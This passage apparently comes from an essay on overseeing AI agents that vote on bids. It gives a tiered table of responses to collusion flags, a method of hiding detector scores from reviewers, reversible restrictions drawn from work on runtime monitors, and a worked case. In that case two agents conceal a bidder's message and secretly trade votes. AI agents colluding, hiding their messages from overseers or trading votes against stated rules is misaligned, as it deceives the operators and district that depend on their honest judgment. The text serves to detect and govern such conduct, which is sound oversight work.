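| Read the log | A flag from a detector with a measured false-alarm rate on similar honest work | No effect on the agents; the reviewer doesn't see the score |
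| Temporary restriction | The flag and one independent sign, such as an undisclosed message | It ends after a fixed time unless a person renews it |
| Removal of somebody else's agent | A specific act that broke a stated rule, after checks for innocent explanations | The operator sees the evidence, can reply, and can appeal to a new reviewer |
| Penalty on a person or firm | Proof to the legal standard, such as instructions, contacts or payments | Full legal process; the score isn't evidence of guilt |

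A reviewer who knows that a detector flagged a meeting may read guilt into ordinary remarks, so it is important to hide the score. The district can mix ten flagged logs with ten random ones and ask the reviewer to judge all twenty. The random logs also give the district a small chance of finding collusion that the detector missed.

Restrictions should be easy to reverse. Dastani and colleagues describe software monitors that halt a system when it deviates from its requirements, and others that insert actions or rewrite the deviating behaviour. The district could similarly postpone the vote, or move the private conversation into the open channel. If waiting would be dangerous, for instance because agents appear to be attacking another company's computers, an operator may have to stop them on the flag alone. The operator should then examine the evidence within hours and compensate anyone it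 stopped by mistake.

Suppose the reviewer reads the log of agents 2 and 4 and finds a message from Birch that neither agent disclosed. The district postpones the vote and gives the bids to five fresh copies of the agents, which all choose Alder. It then finds a private message in which agent 2 offers agent 4 its support at the next meeting in return for a vote for Birch. The rules forbid trading votes, so the district shows both operators the message, hears their replies and removes the agents. To fine the operators, it would still need evidence that they were involved, such as the promise of a commission from Birch's owner, because they may not have expected the agents to trade votes.
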